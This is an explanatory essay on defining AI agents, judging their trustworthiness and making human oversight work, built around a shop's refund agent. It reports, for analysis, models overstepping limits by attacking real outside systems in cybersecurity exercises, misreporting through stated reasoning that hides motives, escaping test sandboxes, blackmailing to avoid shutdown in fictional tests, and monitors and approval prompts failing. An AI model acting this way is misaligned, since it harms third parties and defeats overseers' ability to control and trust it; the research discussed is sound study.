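Whether safeguards should be part of the definition depends on who gains when a system fails to meet it. If the shop's tender asks for an "AI agent", defined as a system that chooses its own tool calls, enforces a payment limit in code and logs every call, a supplier that offers the unguarded version C loses the sale. If a law used the same definition to impose duties on AI agents, that supplier would avoid the duties. A demanding definition therefore works when suppliers want their product to meet it, as with a tender or a safety certificate, but backfires when they want to fall outside it.

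Buyers who want a demanding definition of an agent could draw on *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on agents in small and medium-sized companies. It recommends that an agent in regular use have its own identity rather than a shared account, explicit delegation, only the permissions it needs, auditable actions and credentials that the company can revoke. It also recommends company-wide measures such as a register of agents, an incident process and a kill switch. These are recommendations about what agents *should* have, so a company could also copy them into a tender without taking a position on what an agent is.

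Neutral legal definitions already exist, and some are much older than today's agents. The U.S. Code's definition of an "electronic agent" has been in force since October 2000. *Title 15, §7006* defines it as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses independently to start an action or respond to electronic records, "in whole or in part" without a person reviewing or acting at that moment. Because of the words "in part", a system can meet the definition even if a person reviews some of its work. A system that issues refunds could also meet it if someone checked them the next morning.

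UNCITRAL, the UN commission on trade law, uses a similar definition in the UN General Assembly's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), the subject of a resolution that December. The model law defines an "automated system" as a computer system capable of carrying out actions without the necessary review or intervention of a person. It allows for both deterministic and non-deterministic systems, so the definition should cover version B, whose code fixes the steps, as well as version C. The word "capable" is useful because a shop that asked its staff to approve refunds could still have a system capable of paying without them.

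Neither definition mentions guardrails, so a system falls under it with or without them. Lawmakers can then decide separately what safeguards to require.

However, if version C is an agent under the law but not under the shop's tender, the difference lies in what the shop wants to buy. The tender's definition is a list of requirements, so the reply supports building safeguards into agents but not making them part of the definition.

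Even in a contract, it is safer to keep the requirements separate from the definition. Suppose the contract also makes the supplier liable for any wrong payment by "the AI agent", and the supplier delivers version C without a log. Under the demanding definition, the supplier could argue that the liability clause doesn't apply because what it delivered isn't an AI agent. If the contract defined the term neutrally and required a log in another clause, the supplier would be in breach for leaving out the log and would still be liable for the agent's wrong payments.

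Definitions also get reused for purposes their authors didn't intend. OpenAI wrote its definitions for developers and business leaders, who had good reason to want guardrails. Osmond and Jego drew on that kind of documentation to write a definition for people who draft regulations. Wording about guardrails is harmless in a guide for buyers and may even encourage better products, but in a statute it could exempt the suppliers that took the least care.

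## When an agent's decisions can be trusted

A contract can require a payment limit and a log, but the shop still won't know whether version C, the single refund agent, will make good decisions about refunds below the limit. If staff stop approving each refund, they are trusting the agent in some sense. Some philosophers think people can rely on a machine but can't really trust it.

### Trust and reliance

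In *Trust and Antitrust*, Annette Baier (1986) distinguished trust from reliance. For her, trusting someone means depending on their goodwill, which makes betrayal possible. In her example, Immanuel Kant's daily habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. They relied on his habits without trusting him, so if he had slept in one morning, they might have felt disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them.

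Trustworthiness is different from trust, because people often trust those who don't deserve it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, argues that people should aim to place their trust well rather than to trust more, and that this takes evidence that someone is competent, honest and reliable. A survey showing that the shop's staff trust version C would be evidence of the staff's attitudes, not of whether version C deserves their trust.

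John Lee and Katrina See (2004) made a similar point about machines in *Trust in Automation*. They treat trust as an attitude that affects whether people rely on automation, and argue that it should match what the automation can do. People who trust a system too much misuse it, and those who trust it too little may not use it even when it works well. Trust should also be specific to the task. The shop might have good reason to rely on version C for cracked kettles but not for disputed deliveries.

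*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that none of this should be called trust, because an AI system has no feelings towards the people who depend on it and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. We can predict its behaviour from its record, but Ryan regards that as reliance rather than trust. He also worries that talk of trustworthy AI shifts responsibility away from the people who build and use it.

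Ryan is right about responsibility. A shop that owes a customer £40 should pay it, whatever the shop thinks of its software. But relying on version C isn't much like relying on Kant's daily routine. Kant's neighbours only had to predict one habit, whereas the shop needs version C to interpret an incomplete policy, stay within its authority and report accurately on what it did. Employers look for the same things in a human representative, and a tester can check for them without deciding whether the software has goodwill. "Trustworthy" can mean that a system has the properties that make it reasonable to rely on its decisions. People can trust the supplier and the shop in Baier's fuller sense.

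### What to test

For an agent that acts on someone's behalf, there are at least five such properties:

- Competence: the agent reaches the right result when the request and the policy are clear. Testers can run ordinary cases with known answers, several times each, because the same model may decide differently on different runs.
- Fidelity to what the principal meant: the agent serves the purpose of an instruction as well as its wording. If the shop tells version C to "close complaints quickly", the quickest method is to refund everyone in full. Tests need cases like this, where the wording and the purpose lead to different amounts.
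- Respect for limits: the agent stays within its authority even if that means failing the task. Testers should set a task that the agent can finish only by breaking a rule, and switch off any code that enforces the rule in the test copy. Otherwise they are only testing the code.
- Knowing when to ask: the agent consults someone when the case is unclear or the action exceeds its authority. Testers have to count needless questions as well as missing ones, since an agent that asked about everything would never miss one.
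- Truthful reporting: the agent's account matches what it did. Testers can compare its messages with the log of tool calls. The Era benchmark's goodwill credit, which the agent had no tool to issue, is a test of this kind.

Averaging an agent's scores for competence and respect for limits would hide too much. An agent that ignores limits will often fail before it does much harm if it is clumsy, but it may find a way around them if it is highly competent.

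### How errors build up

Competence on single steps is also a poor guide to competence on long jobs. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability q, the steps are independent, and one wrong step spoils the job. The chance of getting through n steps is

P = qⁿ

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the six-call kettle refund succeeds about 94% of the time, but a 100-step job succeeds only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). For the 100-step job to succeed 90% of the time, each step would need to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

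This calculation leaves out the agent's ability to notice and repair its mistakes. If it catches a fraction c of them in time, an error survives a given step with probability (1 − q)(1 − c), and the formula becomes

P = [1 − (1 − q)(1 − c)]ⁿ

If q stays at 99%, catching half the errors raises the chance of success over 100 steps from 37% to 61%. Catching nine in ten raises it to 90%, the same as if the agent had made a tenth as many errors.

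An agent needs to catch its errors in time to fix them. In the kettle refund, the agent looks up the order again after paying, so it would discover a mistaken £65 payment too late. Comparing the amount with the kettle's price before the payment call would let the agent correct the error before sending the money.

Real steps aren't independent, either. An agent might misread the policy on 1% of jobs, get every step of those jobs wrong and make no other mistakes. It would still be right on 99% of steps, but it would complete 99% of its 100-step jobs, so the simple formula would greatly underestimate its success rate. But it would be worse at correcting its mistakes, because whatever caused it to misread the policy would probably cause it to misread the check. In the jobs that need correction, c could be close to zero.

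### When an agent explains away the evidence

Something like this happened in the tests that Anthropic assessed in September 2026. In four incidents, Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model's task was to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a piece of secret information. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts also did not specify which systems were in scope. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work.

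In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and all of them were apparently security companies' scanners. One scanner leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the security company's live database. Throughout the run, the model's written reasoning mostly described the internet as a simulation.

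Anthropic found that the model could have recognized that it was working on a real system but rarely did. Researchers showed each tool result from the run, without its context, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model clearly drew that conclusion about 1% of the time. When security scanners installed its package, for example, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

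The researchers then reran parts of the transcript with altered evidence. When the model was about to commit to the upload, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs that acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the share that took actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet reliably stopped the original upload plan, and even then 22% of runs looked for a simulated way to do it.

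Reminders became less effective after a few more turns. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the prompt ended with an instruction to touch only the systems named in the task, but in 40% when three of its own turns followed the instruction. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model continues a course of action largely because it has already begun it. This suggests repeating the relevant limit just before payment in a long refund case, though nobody has shown that the effect is as strong in customer service.

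The other models failed differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, since it shared a name with the fictional one, and didn't check whether it was authorised to attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. An internal research model eventually realised that it was on the real internet and stopped at once, but it carried on in most reruns, so the first run is weak evidence of good judgment. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but the surrounding program provided no way to do so, and the model then broke into outside systems.

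These conditions were unusual because the models had instructions to attack something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and found no attempt to hide evidence or pursue a goal beyond the exercise. Anthropic was assessing its own models, however. It has signed an agreement for the evaluation group METR to investigate independently.

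The same tendency also appears outside hacking exercises. In simulated software and data-engineering jobs, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its isolated test environment in 59% of runs. The newer Mythos 5.1 never did, so training can evidently change this behaviour. But on a simulated version of the original exercise, Mythos 5.1 still took a severely harmful action in 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. An automated auditor was trying to provoke such actions, so those figures don't estimate how often they happen in normal work. Mythos 5.1 took them only after correctly stating that the environment was fake.

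### What the stated reasoning leaves out

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) attributed the attacks to Claude's mistaken belief that the targets were simulated. By September, the company regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

There is reason for caution about relying on a model's stated reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked whether models mentioned them. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint could still look like a good argument for the answer.

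Asking the agent directly doesn't settle the matter. When researchers interrupted the Mythos 5 transcript to ask about real-world harm, the model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, or 27% if they described its answer as a private note. When they asked why it was continuing if harm was possible, in 56% of cases it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back in 7%.

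Misleading reasoning can also affect software that supervises the agent. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the agent's reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't. But reasoning can also help a monitor. The same one would probably have missed the internal model's incident if that model's reasoning hadn't mentioned the harm.

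In future, agents may leave less written reasoning to read. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Researchers are working on ways to read a model's internal activity instead. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that translates this activity into ordinary text, although Anthropic warns that such translations can be made up.

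For a refund desk, the log of tool calls is better evidence than either. If version C writes that it checked the order's eligibility, the shop can check the log for that call. The log reliably records that the agent chose £65, though it can't show why.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

Developers train models to behave well in a limited set of situations and hope the behaviour extends to others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied when this happens. Their main tests were fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, an older model.

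Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar dilemmas cut misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant explaining its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of this kind brought it to about 1%. The researchers then tried conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, which worked as well with one twenty-eighth of the data. Although these conversations contained no tool use, they improved the model's behaviour in tests where it used tools, as well as its results on a broader audit.

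Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near copies of a blackmail test, which made the test result misleading. The model blackmailed almost nobody in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. A shop that gives a supplier its acceptance tests in advance could have the same problem, because the supplier might train its agent to pass them and learn little about how the agent handles anything else.

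Other results are mixed:

- Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, first trained models on documents about the principles they were supposed to follow. Two models that then had identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on those documents.
- OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AI made no substantial difference to its scores on more realistic chat and agent tests.
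- Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten known failures, such as deception. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained against, in longer conversations and on larger models.

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier success, in which Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over from giving advice to handling fictional dilemmas. That is a real gain, but it falls far short of showing that the training carries over to everything. The ten failures that Chen and colleagues reduced all had the advantage of public benchmarks, but before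 the incidents Anthropic hadn't been closely tracking the kind of biased reasoning that Mythos 5 displayed.

Mythos 5 also shows how a developer's training can make an agent less likely to stop. Anthropic had built some tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and another without them, and also penalised the second version for unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic released the second version, which employees found much more usable and which had only slightly worse alignment scores. It now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more tasks of this kind averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

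A buyer might well have made the same choice. Needless questions annoy people every day, while a failure to stop may not be noticed until the agent is given a task it can't properly complete.

### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft has tried to state in advance what an agent should favor when it makes decisions. In September 2026 it opened a public consultation on Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. The 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). In an interview for Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for the company's future models.

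Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the code, a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. If version C followed this code and a customer was owed £65 but the limit was £50, it would stop and report the problem rather than send £50 and then £15.

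An explicit ranking is useful because "be helpful" and "stay within your limits" conflict in these cases, and a model without a ranking has to improvise one. A ranking also gives testers something to check. But the code mostly addresses respect for limits. A model could follow it perfectly and still misread the returns policy or give up on refunds it was authorized to make.

A ranking also works only if the model recognises that a rule applies. In Anthropic's tests of biased reasoning, one model argued that publishing a package to a registry "isn't really 'attacking' the registry". A model that reasons like this can rank human control first and still conclude each time that it isn't at stake. When Microsoft published the draft, it had not yet used it in training, so there is no evidence of how well its models would follow it. The work by Kutasov and colleagues suggests that Microsoft would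 do better to train models on the reasons behind the rules than on examples of obedience alone.

### Whether a trustworthy agent still needs supervision

Supervising an agent that does well on all five properties may seem wasteful. The argument is that oversight exists to catch bad decisions, so once an agent makes hardly any, the people watching it only add cost and delay.

It is hard to know whether an agent is reliable enough. Suppose the shop's staff check 1,000 refunds by version C and find no errors. If the true error rate were 0.3%, the chance of finding none would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The shop can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.3%, but only for refunds like those 1,000. If it then raises the limit from £50 to £500, the agent will handle different goods and attract more ambitious fraudsters. The supplier might also replace the model, and the staff's checks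 would then have tested a different agent from the one in use.

Removing supervision changes the conditions in which an agent works. Staff who approve refunds may deter dishonest customers and correct small mistakes without recording them, so the agent's good record may be partly due to them. The model may also respond to signs that it is being tested. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which the model's internal activity indicated a belief that it was being tested, though its output never mentioned this. This doesn't prove that the model would have acted worse without that belief, but it makes the test weaker evidence of how the model will behave in ordinary work.

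Defenders of the argument could reply that no employee meets this standard. A shop lets a new cashier work alone after a few weeks, without having seen how they would behave in every situation. That is a fair objection to demanding proof before giving an agent any freedom. But the shop still checks the cashier's work by counting the till at the end of the day. Cashiers also tend to make separate mistakes, whereas a flaw in version C could, in a single afternoon, affect every conversation that triggers it.

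People who think well of today's models don't necessarily expect future ones to behave as well. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about later systems.

A good record can justify letting version C issue refunds under £50 for cracked kettles without approval, especially since code enforces the limit and the shop therefore needs to trust the agent less. Some checks are still needed, because without them the shop would stop collecting the evidence that justified removing approvals. A small sample is enough to notice a large rise in errors. If the error rate rose to 5%, someone who reviewed 20 random refunds a week and could recognise a bad one would have a 64% chance of finding an error in the first week and an 87% chance within two.

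## Human oversight: what it requires and how well it works

Someone who checks 20 of version C's refunds a week is overseeing it, but only after the money has gone. The shop could also involve people earlier. It has three main options:

- Approval before an action: version C prepares a refund but can't send it until a clerk agrees. This is the usual meaning of "human in the loop".
- Live monitoring: version C acts without asking, while somebody watches and can interrupt it.
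- Review afterwards: somebody looks at finished cases and can reverse a refund or change the agent's instructions.

Suppose version C is about to refund £65 for the £40 kettle. A clerk who has to approve the payment can stop it. Somebody monitoring the agent would have to spot the wrong amount just before the payment call, possibly while several other conversations were running. A reviewer would find the error the next morning, and the shop would have to ask the customer for £25 back. But a reviewer comparing a month of cases might notice that version C often refunds the whole order when only one item is damaged, while a clerk who sees one case at a time could take the £65 for a one-off.

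Approval looks like the safest option because it comes before the harm. That is true only if the clerk notices the mistake.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define human oversight as at least one person supervising a system, typically with the authority to influence what it does. They treat reducing risk as its main purpose, which is also its main purpose under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. They argue that an overseer is effective only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A clerk who approves refunds above £50 could lack any of these.

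Causal power is the ability to affect the outcome. The clerk needs a "reject" button that works, and her rejection has to prevent the refund. If version C responds to a rejected £65 refund by sending £50 and then £15, neither of which needs approval, she had only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. A broken stop button is also a pseudo-option.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well in it. A screen that reads "Order 4417, damaged, refund £65. Approve?" gives the clerk almost no basis for judging the refund. If it also shows that only the kettle broke and that it cost £40, she can see the mistake without knowing anything about language models.

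Self-control means being able to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which could be so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. The clerk's mind could also wander after 200 correct refunds in a row, however conscientious she is.

Having fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. The clerk may want to prevent errors but also have a target for closing cases, so each rejection counts against her. Similarly, if she has to write a report when she overrules the agent but not when she agrees with it, she has a reason to approve refunds she doubts.

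The first three conditions are also the usual conditions for moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues sum up effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this view, the clerk with the uninformative screen isn't morally responsible for the £65 payment, even though the log records her approval. People in that position seem to feel the difference, though such feelings can be mistaken. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants with no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one. A shop that wants to prevent wrong refunds needs a clerk who meets all four conditions, though any clerk with an approval button would do if it only wanted someone to blame.

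Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of control. Their conditions are most useful for working out why oversight fails and what to change, while finding out whether it works at all requires counting the problems overseers catch. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on the conditions with advice for interface designers, who can make an overseer's work more motivating but can't rule out that the overseer has bad intentions.

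### How people supervise a coding agent

Most of the evidence comes from software development, where agents are most common. Anthropic's February 2026 study, which defined agents by their tools, also examined how people supervise agents. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent. For other products built on its models, it analysed a sample of 998,481 separate tool calls.

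At the time of the study, Claude Code asked its user to approve each action by default, but the user could switch to full auto-approval. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions behind them (a turn is the work Claude Code does between starting and stopping). The rise in auto-approval therefore doesn't by itself show that people stop overseeing the agent as they get used to it.

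Anthropic's explanation is that people oversee the agent differently as they gain experience. A beginner who is asked to approve every action rarely needs to interrupt, because they can reject an action before it happens. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. Anthropic therefore argues that experienced users "aren't necessarily abnegating oversight", and that being able to intervene matters more than approving every action.

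The rise in interruptions is decent evidence that experienced users are still paying attention, but weaker evidence that they catch harmful actions. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical context. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input.

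The agent also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. These questions help because users don't have to spot every problem themselves. But an agent that misreads its situation may see no reason to ask. Mythos 5, for example, kept attacking real systems because it treated them as simulated.

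Across the wider sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. The 73% is an upper bound because Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic's manual checks showed that it sometimes found human involvement where there was none. People were involved in 67% of calls on highly complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest.

The second figure depends heavily on what the agents were doing. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can usually test a change and undo it. Version C sends every customer a message, and Anthropic gives emailing a customer as its example of an irreversible action.

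The refund desk also differs from Claude Code in who oversees the agent. Claude Code's user oversees it and has to deal with the consequences if the code breaks. Version C's user is the customer, who has no reason to interrupt an overpayment, so the shop would have to pay someone else to watch.

Anthropic advises policymakers against requiring human approval for every action, which it expects to create friction without necessarily making anything safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it would benefit if policymakers followed this advice. The February figures don't show how many bad actions approval prevents, but a later Anthropic experiment did.

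### Planting a dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers, whom a research vendor recruited to work on coding tasks. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved this command, which never actually ran.

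The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands. On the same commands, auto mode, an automated check that uses a language model to allow or block an agent's actions, stopped 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of the table follows from that:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
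| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring a tester's approval as well as the automated check would have stopped only six more commands, and 110 would still have got past both.

People also did worse in longer sessions, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because testers who click through quickly see more prompts, and those who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start. Even early in a session, people approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so more breaks would not have fixed most of the problem.

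In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so this doesn't prove that people are careless. If one command in a hundred were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which is more telling. They may prefer another method rather than think the plan is dangerous, but they have evidently thought about it. A plan covers a meaningful amount of work, unlike many single commands. For example, if 40 kettles from one batch arrived cracked, a shop might get a better decision by asking the clerk once how to handle the batch than by sending her 40 prompts.

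Too many approval prompts can also lead people to switch them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either bypassed Claude Code's permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. A rule that requires approval for everything may therefore produce less oversight than one that requires it only occasionally.

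The experiment has several limits. Testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they may have cared less about damage than they would in their own projects. They also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the results give a rate for the group but can't show whether some people were reliably good at catching such commands. Anthropic also published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

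A separate comparison of real sessions supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm in each. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. However, users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because they were working on systems that were easier to damage.

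Neither result shows that software does better than a careful human. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic called the switch "arguably a regression" for someone who already reviews every action carefully. Its August article still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice makes sense only if those reviewers have fewer decisions to make than the testers did, and more time and information for each. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post named after Anthropic's article, Willison (2026) agreed that constant confirmation doesn't keep people safe, but pointed out that the automated check would still have let through 11% of the commands.

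### Reviewing code that agents have finished

Reviewers of finished code see more than a single command. When a coding agent completes a change, it submits a pull request. A person then approves it, asks for changes or only comments before the project adopts the code.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 pull requests from agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. The reviews came from public projects over about seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. When Yu and colleagues divided the reviews into tenths by the reviewer's experience, the rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers and fell for 28%.

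Some simple explanations don't fit the data. The pull requests didn't get smaller, and a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did. Reviewers weren't becoming more lenient towards everyone either, since the approval rate for code written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June.

Yu and colleagues say that leaves three possibilities. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code deserved more trust. They may have been overloaded, since the median time before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Or they may have become habituated, inspecting less because earlier approvals had seemed to turn out well. Yu and colleagues favour habituation, mainly because comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The drop was larger among reviewers whose approval rates had risen more.

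However, the comments are not enough to determine whether the code improved or reviewers stopped looking for faults. Reviewers would approve more and comment less in either case. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly, and the agents were updated during 2025, which may have improved their code.

A later analysis of the same data makes habituation look less certain. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, confirmed the rise in approvals but found no steady decline in four measures of how informative the comments were, including how often they referred to specific pieces of code and how often they asked for a change. The average comment stayed about the same length, though individual reviewers' writing changed in different directions. Reviewers were therefore leaving fewer comments of much the same quality, which could mean that they were still reading the code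 and finding less to criticise, or that they were reading fewer of the changes closely.

Even in the last tenth, reviewers approved fewer than half of the pull requests, so they were not simply rubber-stamping them. The study included no deliberately planted faults, so it can't show how many faults reviewers missed.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers met similar problems long before language models. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong. Sterz and colleagues note that a reliable system makes this bias more likely, because people can sensibly turn their attention elsewhere when the system is nearly always right. If nothing bad happens for a while, this can develop into what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

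*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses industrial plants and aircraft, argues that designers who think human operators are unreliable try to automate them away, but leave them the tasks the designers couldn't automate. Designers also expect operators to monitor the machine, which people do badly. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on something for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

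Claude Code rarely requires long periods of vigilance, since its median turn lasted around 45 seconds in Anthropic's February study. But the longest 0.1% of turns had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in a few months, and watching one of those from start to finish would require sustained attention.

An operator also has to take over when something goes wrong, which takes more skill than running the plant on a normal day. But skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator may lose them after months of monitoring. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators wouldn't have the same skills. The shop could have this problem too. The first clerks to approve version C's refunds would probably have handled refunds themselves, but their successors might never have decided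 one without it.

Bainbridge thought the more serious irony was that a company may install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to judge those decisions. The operator has little basis for deciding which to accept, and Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". A clerk at the refund desk can still judge simple cases, since comparing £65 with the price of a kettle takes seconds. The clerk would find it much harder to judge whether an agent was right to reject a claim as fraudulent after comparing it with thousands of others.

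### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They sum up their claim as "oversight degrades the overseer". They published the paper in August, the same month as Anthropic's experiment.

An agent's user is supposed to supervise it while trying to get their own work done. The agent generates plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them, so users take shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, assume that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct if it passes its tests. As users do less of the work themselves, they lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes, and beginners may never acquire it.

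Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. Developers often use people's approval as a sign that a model has done well. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training could favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which users would then check even less carefully. At the refund desk, version C might learn to write "damage confirmed, refund due" because clerks approve short, confident messages more often than ones that mention a doubt.

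Some parts of this argument have better evidence than others. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that people approve things they haven't properly checked, but it doesn't show lasting harm to their abilities, because a decline within one session could disappear after a night's sleep. For longer-term effects, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own reports and on studies of other tasks. One of these studies, which they describe as initial evidence, found reduced brain connectivity in people who used language models to write essays. They present the training loop as a potential problem and haven't observed it in a deployed agent.

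Like Anthropic, Mitchell and colleagues think that approving an agent's every step works badly. But they expect monitoring to become passive, while Anthropic's February study suggests that experienced users move on to active monitoring. The rise in interruptions supports Anthropic's view, at least for programmers. However, neither of Anthropic's studies measured how many dangerous actions people caught while monitoring, so the disagreement is unresolved.

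### Making oversight work better

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to design agents around the needs of overseers, and deployers to organise the work so that people stay alert and keep their skills. Several of their proposals would suit the refund desk:

- Deciding first: the clerk enters the amount she would refund before she sees version C's figure. She would enter £40, and the £65 would then stand out.
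- Automatic checks: code compares each refund with the price of the item, which leaves the clerk more time for questions of judgment, such as whether a photograph shows damage or ordinary wear.
- Planted errors, or "canaries": the shop mixes a few refunds that it knows to be wrong into the clerk's queue and records whether she catches them.
- Practice: clerks regularly decide some cases without the agent.
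- Rotation and breaks: nobody approves refunds all day.
- Separate roles: the person who approves refunds has no target for closing cases and gains nothing from saying yes.

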